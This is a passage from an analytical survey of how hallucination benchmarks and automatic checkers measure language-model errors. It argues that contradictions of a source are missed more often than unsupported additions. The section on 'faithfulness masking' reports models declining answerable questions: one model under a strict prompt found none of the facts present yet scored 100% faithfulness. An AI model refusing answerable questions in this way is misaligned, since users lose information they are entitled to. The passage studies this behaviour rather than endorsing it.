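The two are equal when *w* is 3. A is the better choice for someone who thinks contradictions are five times as bad, and B for someone who thinks they are twice as bad. Using a pooled error rate is equivalent to setting *w* to 1.

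Estimating separate rates requires a larger test, however. With only 200 answers, B would average two or three contradictions and A would usually make none, a difference too small to rely on.

### A perfect score for refusing

A model that declines every question can get a perfect score for faithfulness, much as "No comment" does for truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, call this illusion "faithfulness masking". They inserted invented facts into text from Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about 2 million tokens long, which they shortened to fit each model. They then asked 30 questions. Some required a fact from the text, some required an inference from it, and others tested faithfulness by checking whether the model recognised that the text didn't contain the answer.

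The models answered the quizzes under two prompts. The standard prompt allowed them to give the most logical answer that followed from the text. The strict prompt also told them to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table gives the results, in per cent, with the text at each model's maximum length.

| Model | Stated facts found, standard prompt | Stated facts found, strict prompt | Faithfulness, standard prompt | Faithfulness, strict prompt |
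|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 97 | 86 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89 | 72 | 73 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 67 | 78 | 77 |

With the strict prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini has the highest faithfulness of the four but misses more than a quarter of the facts that are there. DeepSeek V3.2 became slightly more faithful with almost no increase in missed facts, so a strict prompt doesn't have to cause needless refusals.

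The most extreme case came from a second experiment, which scattered ten facts through the text in various patterns. When most of the facts were near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini with the strict prompt found none of them but scored 100% for faithfulness. With the standard prompt, it found 60% and scored 80%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili blame over-cautious refusal, but in another pattern concentrated on the middle, the model found nothing with either prompt, so the strict instruction can't explain that failure. Each of these scores is based on about ten questions from a single quiz.

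A "Not mentioned" answer can also contradict the input. Suppose someone asks the clinic's chatbot when the York site opens, and it replies that the notice gives no opening time, when in fact it does. The reply sounds cautious, but the notice alone is enough to refute it, so it meets the test for a contradiction in *HAD*. The faithfulness score in this experiment can't capture such a reply, because it comes only from questions whose answers really are missing. The score for stated facts does count the reply as an error, but a chatbot that wrongly answers "at 9" gets the same zero. Neither score shows how often a model contradicted the text.

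The first phase of judging in FACTS Grounding discourages blanket refusals, but a response can fulfil a request and still omit most of the important information.

### Accurate answers that leave things out

Measuring omissions requires a complete list of the facts an answer should contain, and hardly any benchmark has one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses public timing data from Formula 1, which record every lap and tyre change, to provide such lists. Models have to explain 7,253 decisions from 157 races, in English, Spanish or Portuguese. One type of decision is the undercut, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to get ahead on fresher ones. For an undercut, the list contains the lap on which each driver stopped, the move and its outcome, and the time gained.

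A program splits each explanation into claims and checks each one against the data, labelling it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the data support, as in FActScore, and coverage is the share of the listed facts that the model states correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The one-sentence summary of the clinic notice, for example, left out Dr Osei and has a precision of 1.00, a coverage of 0.43 (three of seven facts) and an F1 of 0.60.

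Santillana tested six large models on a sample of 207 decisions. The table gives the English and Portuguese results.

| Model | English: precision | English: coverage | English: F1 | Portuguese: precision | Portuguese: coverage | Portuguese: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
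| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

In Portuguese, the models ranked first and last by precision swap places when ranked by F1, which also counts coverage. Grok 4.3 falls from first to last, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from last to first. The paper's abstract presents Grok's fall as the main result without saying that it happened only in Portuguese. In English, Grok ranks first by F1, and the largest change is DeepSeek V3.2's rise from last to third.

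In the English comparison, a content filter on the hosting platform blocked 71 cases for Grok and DeepSeek, about a third, so the six models weren't all scored on the same decisions. The missing cases probably don't fully explain the two models' high coverage in English, because both still covered more than 70% of the facts in Spanish, where the filter blocked only three cases.

To test whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for all of them, Santillana told five of them to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that poor prompting doesn't explain the low coverage. But it is odd for a model to report a third as many facts when asked for more, and Santillana also warns that failed calls to the program that extracts the claims can silently count as zero coverage. Such an error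 briefly reversed one of the paper's rankings before Santillana rescored the outputs. The prompting result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Precision and F1 again ranked the models differently on weather forecasts based on official US records. In English, DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models, at 0.864, and by far the highest F1, at 0.857. A weather record contains only a few facts, so the models had less to leave out.

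Coverage also gives some information about contradictions. A model that reverses a listed fact loses precision because the claim is wrong, and loses coverage because it hasn't reported the fact correctly. A model that adds the twelve nurses to a complete summary loses only precision. Still, the two scores aren't enough to identify a contradiction. One summary might address all seven facts in the clinic notice but wrongly say that Dr Osei supports the move. Another might leave Dr Osei out and add the nurses. Each summary makes seven claims, six of them right, and covers six of the seven facts, so both score 0.86 on every measure.

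The labels in Santillana's benchmark would distinguish these two summaries. In one briefing, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that Max Verstappen's attempt to pass George Russell by stopping a lap later had failed. The data show that it worked, and the program labelled the claim as contradicted. However, the comparison of the six models does not give separate rates for contradicted claims.

Even with a complete list of facts to check against, the program can miss errors because it checks only the kinds of claim it was built to recognise. One model was asked to explain how a driver held off a rival, using data that mentioned a protected teammate but didn't name them. The model said the teammate was Verstappen and that the move had changed the title fight. The program extracted neither claim and gave the explanation a perfect precision score.

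### Right answers after wrong steps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a benchmark that scores only the answer misses any misreading in the reasoning. For *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 chains of reasoning by ten models. The questions came from four existing datasets, two that require facts from several Wikipedia passages and two made up of logic questions from exams. The models received all the text they needed, and a step counted as unfaithful if it contradicted that text or went beyond what it supported.

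Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. They chose chains on which three LLM judges had disagreed, so this rate doesn't represent ordinary use. But at least in difficult cases, a correct answer is poor evidence that every step was faithful.

Some of those steps are fairly harmless to a reader who wants only the answer. One question asks for the main airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. The passages don't say where the team is based, but the model named the right airport by using a fact from outside them, that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. In another example, a model misread an argument about fraud, corrected the mistake in its next step and answered correctly.

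Others are plain contradictions. One passage states that the French won the Battle of Borodino, but Qwen3-14B concluded that the Russians had won, because the passage also says that their army "withstood" the battle.

How common such steps are depends on the error categories. For the Wikipedia questions, GRACE has four: claims that no passage supports, contradictions, confusions (such as attaching a fact to the wrong person), and claims that information is missing when it is there. When two language models reviewed the same reasoning, contradictions made up only 5% to 6% of the errors and confusions 44% to 47%, but many of the confusions would also count as contradictions in the sense used here. For example, one model wrote that the Finnish term for a type of college is "hogeschool", when the passage gives "ammattikorkeakoulu" for Finland and "hogeschool" for the Netherlands. If all the confusions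 and false claims of missing information counted as contradictions, the share would be between 55% and 60%. The true figure is between these extremes, so even a benchmark that reports contradictions separately can understate them if it defines the category narrowly.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found a wider gap in faithfulness between answers and reasoning in two small models. The models answered questions about news articles, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers and each sentence of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage judged faithful to the article.

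| Model | Final answer | Every sentence of the reasoning | Every key sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 28.4 | 52.9 |

The 6% makes the problem look worse than it is, because one bad sentence fails the whole chain and reasoning contains asides that have little to do with the answer. Nie and colleagues therefore also looked at only the sentences the answer depended on most, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The problem also looks milder when sentences are counted individually. About 8% of Qwen3-1.7B's sentences were unfaithful when it answered correctly, compared with about 20% when it answered wrongly. All of these figures rely on an LLM judge and combine contradictions with unsupported statements.

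A model can answer one question correctly despite misreading the input, then get a later question wrong because of the same misreading. Nie and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 write new questions about the points on which the reasoning had been unfaithful. The two small models gave unfaithful answers to 59% and 49% of them. In the clinic example, a model might reason that Dr Osei supported the move and that the site opens at 8, and then correctly answer a question about opening hours. The misreading would do no harm until the next patient asked who had opposed the move. The percentages exaggerate the danger, though, because the researchers chose, from five candidate questions for each case, the one that produced the most errors.

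Training on final answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful. Nie and colleagues rewarded the DeepSeek model only for correct answers, and its answers became more faithful while its reasoning became less so. Pham and colleagues found a similar effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Rewarding its answers improved them but lowered the average faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7% to 63.6%, as scored by one judge. When they also rewarded faithful steps, the average rose to 74.6% and the answers improved further. A 4-billion-parameter version showed no such fall in faithfulness, so the effect may be weaker in some models.

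Another approach is to design questions that separate the causes of error in advance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, argue that scoring only the output shows how bad hallucinations are but not where they come from. Each of their 9,448 items targets one of four failures: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, or failure to follow an instruction. Among 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 13.90%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 14.29%.

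That overall rate is the plain average of the four, so it can hide a model's weak point. Wu and colleagues found that none of three common remedies (adding examples to the prompt, tuning a model to follow instructions, and training it on reasoning) consistently improved results on all four types. In the average, a gain on one type could cancel a loss on another.

*PRISM* also has no category for contradicting a source text. It puts its 642 summarising items under faulty reasoning, together with mathematics and code, so a summary that reversed Dr Osei's opinion would presumably count as the same kind of error as a wrong sum. The diagnosis depends on each item testing only one ability, which is hard to arrange for summaries because a bad one could result from misreading the text, choosing the wrong facts or ignoring the instructions.

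### When one number is enough

Pooling is defensible for users who want to know about any departure from the source text, whatever its type. An editor who checks every flagged sentence in a summary of court testimony, for example, has to remove invented details as well as reversed ones. For that editor, the best checker misses the fewest errors without raising too many false alarms, and a pooled score measures this directly.

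Pooled labels are also more reliable than labels for each type of error, so splitting a total into categories adds some labeling errors. The annotators for *GRACE* agreed more on whether a step was faithful (kappa of 0.82) than on the type of error (0.75). The best checker in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 81.5 for finding unfaithful steps and 72.1 for naming the type.

But a checker can benefit from knowing the error types even if its users need only a pooled score. When Pham and colleagues removed the list of error types from the prompt and asked only whether each step was faithful, the F1 for finding unfaithful steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8 for Gemma-4-31B and from 74.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3.5-27B.

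The distinction matters most when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If the clinic's chatbot adds that York has a railway station, the notice doesn't support it, but a patient may find it useful. A wrong opening time may lead her to arrive when the clinic is closed. The distinction also matters for an agent that reads an appointment system and then books a slot. A company choosing between models A and B for either job needs a separate rate for each kind of error.

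The type of error also matters to anyone trying to fix a model. An instruction not to make things up targets answers that the text doesn't contain, and a better retriever can supply missing passages. Neither is an obvious fix for a model that was given the right sentence and reversed its meaning. A developer who sees only a 4% error rate can't tell which problem to work on.

Benchmarks such as RAGTruth and FaithBench could report each model's rate for each type of error with little extra work, because annotators have already labelled the types. FACTS Grounding would need judges that can distinguish contradictions from additions.

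## How well automatic checkers find contradictions

The argument is that automatic checkers miss contradictions more often than unsupported additions. One published checker does so by a wide margin. There is less evidence for other kinds of checkers, and there is little reason to expect the same gap in some of them, given how they work. All the checkers in this section use both the source text and the output, unlike methods that compare a model's repeated answers.

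Some researchers expect the opposite. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) says that contradictions of a source are often easier to detect, because a checker can compare them with what the source states. In its example, a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome. "Rome" doesn't occur in the document, so even a program that only compares words would detect the error. A checker might miss "Dr Osei supported the move", though, because every word in it occurs in the clinic notice.

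### Similarity methods

The simplest checkers measure how closely an output resembles its source and treat a low resemblance as a warning. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, use one such measure as a baseline. It takes all the sequences of *n* words in the output and calculates the share that the source doesn't contain:

novelty = 1 − (sequences in the output that also occur in the source) / (all sequences in the output)

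The table applies this formula to five statements about the clinic.

| Output | Relation to the notice | New single words | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Patel supported the move." | Supported | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| "Dr Osei was against the move." | Supported | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| "Dr Osei supported the move." | Contradiction | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| "The clinic moved to Hull." | Contradiction | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
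| "The York site has twelve nurses." | Unsupported addition | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

The false statement about Dr Osei gets a perfect score for faithfulness on single words. It gets the worst possible score on three-word sequences, but so does the true statement that she was against the move. No cut-off in either column separates the errors from the faithful outputs. A program that looks for new names would catch "Hull" but miss the false claim about Dr Osei, because her name is in the notice.

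More advanced methods compare embeddings of whole sentences. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A checker of this kind finds the source sentence most similar to the output sentence and flags the output if that similarity is low. Here the nearest sentence is "Dr Osei opposed the move and Dr Patel supported it", which has the same people, event and verb. Replacing "opposed" with "supported" in the output also changes its embedding less than one might expect. According to *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), earlier research has firmly established that words with opposite meanings have high cosine similarity. Such words tend to appear in the same kinds of sentence.

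*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that embedding-based scores completely separated faithful from hallucinated answers on one set of questions, but that HaluEval's errors were too close in meaning to their sources for similarity scores to detect. The paper predicts that similarity checkers will get worse as models improve, because better models make more believable errors. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on comparing datasets that differ in task as well as in the model that wrote the errors.

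O'Neill and colleagues also tested the simple measures on contradictions alone. Their dataset, ContraTales, has 2,000 short stories with a final sentence that either fits the story or logically contradicts it, such as a bald man going for a haircut. A classifier using word novelty scored an F1 of 0.66, and one using new names scored 0.55. If half the endings are contradictory, as the design suggests, flagging every story would score 0.67.

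### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To check a summary, a program splits it into sentences or claims and pairs each one with the whole source text or with each source sentence.

The model should label "Dr Osei supported the move" as neutral against the notice's first and third sentences, and as a contradiction of the second. It should label "The York site has twelve nurses" as neutral against all three. The model has therefore learned a separate category for contradictions, and words shared with the source don't alone count as evidence for a statement.

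The program then combines the results. If it checks only for entailment, it flags every claim that no source sentence entails, so it would flag the claims about Dr Osei's supposed support and the nurses without distinguishing them. If it also uses the contradiction probability, it can report contradictions separately from claims that are merely unsupported.

Checking one sentence at a time has a cost, because some contradictions depend on several sentences. If a contract says on page 3 that "the tenant" means Mr Hall and on page 90 that the tenant pays for repairs, neither sentence alone contradicts "Mr Hall doesn't pay for repairs". A long source also gives the model more chances to find a contradiction that isn't there, for example between the opening hours of two different clinics. Suppose that each comparison has a 1% chance of a false contradiction and that these mistakes are independent.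 With *n* source sentences, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose a checker compares a claim with each sentence of the input and has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a contradiction each time. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3% for a three-sentence notice and 87% for a 200-sentence contract. The checker therefore needs either a very strict threshold for reporting contradictions, which lowers recall, or a way to pick out the relevant sentences first.

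In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) describes entailment models as particularly effective at detecting where an output departs from a supplied text, but says their results depend on how well the program splits the output into claims. The three categories are a good reason to doubt that these models share a major weakness in detecting contradictions. Confirming this would require separate recall figures for contradictions and additions.

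### Trained checkers

Researchers also train models specifically to find hallucinations. One such model, MiniCheck, decides whether a document supports a claim. Its developers trained it on artificial examples, and *FaithLens* (Si, Wang et al., 2025) reports that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version performs comparably to GPT-4o.

Si and colleagues' own checker, FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters and explains its verdicts. To make training examples, they gave a larger model documents and claims from existing datasets and had it write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. They discarded examples in which the verdict didn't match the known label or the explanation didn't make the right label more likely. They trained FaithLens on the rest, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. FaithLens earned separate rewards for a correct verdict, an explanation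 that led an untrained model to the correct verdict, and the right format.

Si and colleagues report that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 tasks. But it gives the same label to claims that contradict the document, misinterpret it or can't be verified from it. The reward for a correct verdict is the same for every type of error, so a model trained mostly on additions could earn high rewards while remaining weak on contradictions. One filter groups training examples by embedding to keep them varied, but "Dr Osei supported the move" and "Dr Osei opposed the move" would probably end up in the same group.

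LettuceDetect labels each output token as hallucinated or not, instead of classifying whole claims. It is an encoder, a model that processes a text all at once and produces a list of numbers for each token. It processes the source and the output together, so for the false statement about Dr Osei, its input includes both "supported" and the source's statement that she opposed the move. In principle, it can therefore learn that this combination is an error.

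### A checker that hides each word

Yamada and Arase's method, published in August 2026, uses the same encoder as LettuceDetect, ModernBERT-large, but never shows the encoder the word being checked. They assume that a reader who knows the source could guess a faithful word from it but not a hallucinated one.

1. It replaces one token of the output with a blank, called a mask.
2. The encoder reads the source and the rest of the output, and produces an embedding *m* for the mask and an embedding *dⱼ* for each source token.
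3. The program finds the source token that best matches the mask. Its confidence is that token's similarity, c = maxⱼ cos(m, dⱼ).
4. If the confidence is below 0.68, it flags the hidden token. It then moves on to the next one.

The method flags a word made up of several tokens only if it flags every one of those tokens. It is also meant to show the user which part of the source to look at, and it uses the best match to do this.

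Yamada and Arase trained the encoder on RAGTruth's question-answering and news-summary outputs, hiding short phrases instead of single tokens. Each phrase had two masks, so its confidence was the sum of two similarities and could be as high as 2. The training penalty was

- max(0, c − 0.8) for a hallucinated phrase
- max(0, 1.4 − c) for a faithful phrase

This pushes the confidence of hallucinated phrases below 0.8 and that of faithful ones above 1.4. Hallucinated phrases above 1.4 and faithful phrases below 0.8 count double.

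No token in the notice fits the blank in "The York site has ___ nurses" well, so the confidence should be low and the method should flag "twelve". The word "opposed" fits the blank in "Dr Osei ___ the move" very well, so the confidence should be high and the method should accept the hidden word, whatever it is.

As the paper describes the method, the score doesn't depend on the hidden token. If "supported" and "opposed" are single tokens, they get the same score in this position because the encoder reads the same input for both. Yamada and Arase give a related explanation for the missed contradictions. A contradiction usually has closely related text in the source, which raises the similarity that the method relies on.

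One of their examples is almost the same as Dr Osei's case. In the source, a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in executions. In the output, it "has urged" laws prohibiting participation. The method found the right evidence by matching "urged" with "oppose", but its confidence was 0.787 and it passed the word as faithful. It did catch the incorrect number of employees in the sentence about the ADA, where the surrounding words had also changed and its confidence was only 0.471.

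The table shows the share of hallucinated characters that the method found in RAGTruth, in per cent.

| Type of error | Question answering | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident unsupported addition | 87.6 | 50.1 | 75.8 |
| Subtle unsupported addition | 91.2 | 37.7 | 82.9 |
| Evident contradiction | 14.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Subtle contradiction | None marked | 18.3 | 18.3 |

The gap is large in both tasks but larger in question answering. In news summaries the method also missed about half of the additions.

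One of the two authors also checked 700 words by hand, ten from each of 70 outputs. The method missed 32 of the 41 words in contradictions but only 12 of the 71 in unsupported additions. It also wrongly flagged 74 of the 588 faithful words, or 13%. The share of contradicted words it flagged was not much higher, at 22%.

### How far these results apply

Counting characters or words probably understates how well the method finds contradictions. RAGTruth's annotators marked nearly 200 characters in the ADA example, most of them in words that also occur in the source. A checker that flags only "twenty" has found the error, but only six characters count as detected, about 3% of the total. Some of the 32 missed words may also have been harmless words inside a longer contradiction. But in an invented sentence, most words have no match in the source, so the method can flag nearly all of them.

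Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that would treat the two cases more equally. Their Span Coverage F1 counts an annotated stretch of text as found if the checker flags any shorter stretch entirely inside it. They tested the measure on outputs that several people had annotated, treating one person's marks as the checker's. Where those marks lay inside the area the others had marked, the average score was 0.605 when calculated by characters and 1.000 under the new measure. The new measure can be too generous, because flagging a single character in each annotated stretch also earns a perfect score. Used alongside the character-based score, it would still show how many separate contradictions a checker had found.

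The results also come from only one method, which is not the strongest. The table compares it, again by characters, with two others that Yamada and Arase trained on the same data.

| Checker | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Questions: F1 | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
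| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 45.0 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 64.1 | 37.9 | 47.6 |
| Masked-word method | 40.9 | 82.7 | 54.8 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

The masked-word method has the best recall on both tasks, which is useful to someone who doesn't mind false alarms. LettuceDetect has a better F1 on both, but the paper doesn't break down its results by type.

We can infer almost nothing about how well LettuceDetect finds contradictions from its overall recall. On the news summaries, its recall of 35.5% means that it found about 6,390 of the 17,991 marked characters. It could have reached that score by finding every contradiction and hardly any additions, or no contradictions and 54% of the additions, though both extremes are unlikely.

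Since the masked-word method hides the very word that causes the contradiction, its low recall can't be assumed for checkers that read that word.

### Other results by type of error

In the closest comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to find, classify and correct errors. They tested it on outputs with inserted errors. The table shows results for some of their error categories.

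| Category | Precision, % | Recall, % | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseless information | 86.2 | 83.5 | 127 |
| Contradiction with input content | 81.9 | 63.3 | 150 |
| Information omission | 74.4 | 67.4 | 95 |
| Task requirement inconsistency | 50.6 | 44.1 | 102 |
| Factual recall error | 41.2 | 31.8 | 66 |
| Factual inference error | 69.2 | 16.7 | 54 |

The model correctly labelled 95 of the 150 contradictions and 106 of the 127 unsupported additions. With samples of this size, a gap of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is in the same direction as in RAGTruth but much smaller.

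However, this figure measures recall of the exact label, and the model often confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output. If it called "Dr Osei supported the move" a self-contradiction, it would have found the error but mislabelled it. A yes-or-no test would count that as correct, so the gap in finding contradictions may be less than 20 points. The type-naming test on AuthenHallu had a similar limitation.

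GPT-4o inserted the errors in both the training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-4o's errors. Contradictions of the input were still much easier to label than wrong facts about the world, which the model often marked as correct because it lacked the necessary knowledge. If the source text is available, the checker can compare the output with it.

O'Neill and colleagues found a gap with a different method, called a linear probe. A language model reads the source followed by a possible last sentence, and the probe uses the model's internal activity at the final full stop. That activity is a list of numbers *h*, and the probe estimates the probability of a hallucination as

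ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe had an F1 of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries with fabricated details, but only 0.75 on ContraTales. With the largest model they tried, its score on ContraTales was 0.84.

This supports the claim that contradictions are harder to find, but the datasets differ in more than the type of error. The news datasets contain real articles, while ContraTales has stories written by one model and endings written by another. Finding its contradictions also requires an inference, since the story may not mention haircuts at all. Dr Osei's case requires no inference because her opposition to the move is explicit in the notice.

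FaithBench labels intrinsic and extrinsic errors separately, so it could provide a better comparison. Xu and colleagues tested several checkers on it but gave only overall scores, which don't show how well the checkers found each type of error. Balanced accuracy was 56.3% for GPT-4o, 55.7% for Vectara's HHEM, and 57.7% for Xu and colleagues' own yes-or-no model, all only slightly better than guessing. Low scores are unsurprising because FaithBench uses passages chosen for disagreement among checkers.

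When the source is structured data, a checker can sometimes find contradictions by looking up the right value. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NabaOS, a system that checks an AI agent's claims against a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records the number of results and the facts the tool returned. In the developers' own test, NabaOS caught 89.1% of claims that conflicted with a returned fact and 87.6% of wrong counts, compared with 94.2% of invented tool calls and 78.4% of invented sources. Contradictions were therefore not consistently harder to catch than inventions in this test.

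The clinic's booking agent could use the same approach. If the receipt lists 14 May as the first free slot and the agent offers 12 May, a program can find the contradiction by comparing the dates. The comparison is harder if the agent writes that the patient can be seen "early next week", because the program must first work out which dates that covers.

### LLM judges

A developer can also give the source and the output to a general-purpose model and ask whether they conflict. The model needs no special training and can read the whole source at once. The developer can define both types of error in the instructions and ask for a separate verdict on each, though most published tests use a single verdict.

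*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Five were decision models, which choose from fixed verdicts and give each a probability instead of writing text. The sixth was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed every judge to flag a response if it contradicted the source or added something the source couldn't support.

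| Judge | Hallucinated responses missed, % | Faithful responses flagged, % | Balanced accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31 | 3 | 82.7 |
| gpt-6-sol | 6 | 29 | 82.7 |
| jev | 21 | 14 | 82.5 |
| d1 | 41 | 7 | 75.8 |
| clef | 60 | 3 | 68.2 |
| gpt-6-luna | 2 | 70 | 64.0 |

The three best judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make very different mistakes. The judge pplx misses almost a third of the hallucinated responses, while gpt-6-sol misses few but flags more than a quarter of the faithful ones as hallucinated.

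Liu and colleagues don't separate contradictions from additions, but gpt-6-sol missed only about 56 of the 943 hallucinated responses, so a gap as large as the masked-word method's is unlikely. If 200 of those responses contained only contradictions, and all 56 misses were among them, the judge would still have found 72% of the 200. The figure could be lower if far fewer responses contained only contradictions. Responses that contain both types don't show how well the judge finds contradictions, because it gets full credit for detecting either type.

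Errors were harder to detect when they were subtle or when the response had few of them. The judge pplx flagged 71% of the responses that had at least one evident error, but only 42% of the 77 whose errors were all subtle. For gpt-6-sol, the figures were 95% and 78%. The number of errors also mattered, as pplx flagged 57% of responses with a single error and 96% of those with three or more. A single subtle contradiction in a long summary is therefore probably among the easiest errors to miss.

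Liu and colleagues also used documents that contradict themselves. This is a different kind of error, but the judge still has to compare two statements. When a sentence that contradicted the original text was added, pplx found 91% of the contradictions and gpt-6-sol found 93%. When the false sentence replaced the original one, they found 32% and 53%. Checking a summary is more like the first case, because the source still contains the true statement. Wrong numbers and negations were also easier to find than changes in someone's perspective or emotion, of which pplx found 31% and gpt-6-sol 40%. Reversing Dr Osei's opinion may belong to that harder group, though the group has only 58 examples.

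Combining several judges can improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues used pplx as the first judge and sent the 20% of responses it was least confident about to jev. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% at about 1% of gpt-6-sol's cost. But jev can't correct the first judge when it confidently accepts a contradiction, because those responses aren't passed on.

Smaller models also differ greatly in how readily they flag errors. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee et al., 2026) tested judges on Korean conversations about finance, half of them with an inserted error. Some of the errors were contradictions made by a small change, such as a wrong number or an altered qualification. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 96% of the hallucinated responses, but its precision of 52% means it also flagged about 88% of the faithful ones. Qwen3-8B flagged only 53% of the hallucinated responses and about 9% of the faithful ones. High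 recall on contradictions would therefore be weak evidence that a checker works well unless its false-alarm rate were also known.

### A bias towards answering "False"

Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, found one possible cause of false alarms. They turned each of 2,290 yes-or-no questions, which came with a supporting text, into a true statement and a false one. Judging either statement requires the same knowledge, so an unbiased model should make about as many mistakes on the true statements as on the false ones.

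All three models tested made more mistakes on the true statements. In one example, about a question on quartz, ChatGPT rejected both the statement that the answer was "No" and the statement that it was "Yes". The table leaves out cases in which the model gave no clear verdict.

| Model, 2023 version | True statements judged false, % | False statements judged true, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 27 |
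| ChatGPT | 47 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 26 | 18 |

Song and colleagues call the rejection of a true statement a false negative, but for a checker that looks for errors, it is a false alarm. The bias would therefore make a judge more likely to flag both the incorrect statement "Dr Osei supported the move" and the correct one, "Dr Patel supported the move".

When errors are rare, false alarms can hide a real difference between models. In the earlier example, models A and B each gave 1,000 answers, with errors in 42 of A's and 22 of B's. Suppose that each answer is a single statement and that the judge makes mistakes at GPT-4's rates. It would flag about 283 of A's answers (34 errors and 249 correct answers) and 272 of B's (18 errors and 254 correct answers). The measured error rates would be 28% for A and 27% for B, even though A makes almost twice as many errors.

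These rates come from difficult questions that often need several steps of reasoning, and the bias was smaller on a second, easier set. Having the model rewrite the text and the question first reduced ChatGPT's rejections of true statements from 47% to 38% but raised GPT-4's from 26% to 45%. In 2026, gpt-6-sol still tends to flag too much and pplx too little, so developers need to measure the bias of the judge they use.

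### How unequal recall distorts a ranking

A checker that misses one type of error more often than another favours models that make the first type. The table breaks down the errors of models A and B by type and shows how many of them two checkers would find on average. The first checker has the recall of Xu and colleagues' model, and the second has the recall that the masked-word method achieved on evident errors.

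| | A: additions | A: contradictions | A: total | B: additions | B: contradictions | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 40 | 2 | 42 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Recall of 83.5% and 63.3% | 33.4 | 1.3 | 34.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| Recall of 75.8% and 15.8% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 30.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 9.5 |

These figures are only illustrative, because they ignore false alarms and apply recall for labels or characters to whole errors, which nobody has shown to be valid. They still show the direction of the distortion. B makes about half as many errors as A, but the second checker misses most of B's contradictions, so B appears to make less than a third as many.

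The effect is greater for users who care most about contradictions. The real counts make A the better choice when *w*, the harm of a contradiction relative to an addition, is above 3. If *r*ₐ is the checker's recall on additions and *r*꜀ its recall on contradictions, the detected errors move this threshold to

w = 3 × rₐ / r꜀

This gives about 4 for the first checker and 14 for the second. A clinic that considers contradictions five times as harmful should choose A. It would do so if it relied on the first checker, but would choose B if it relied on the second.

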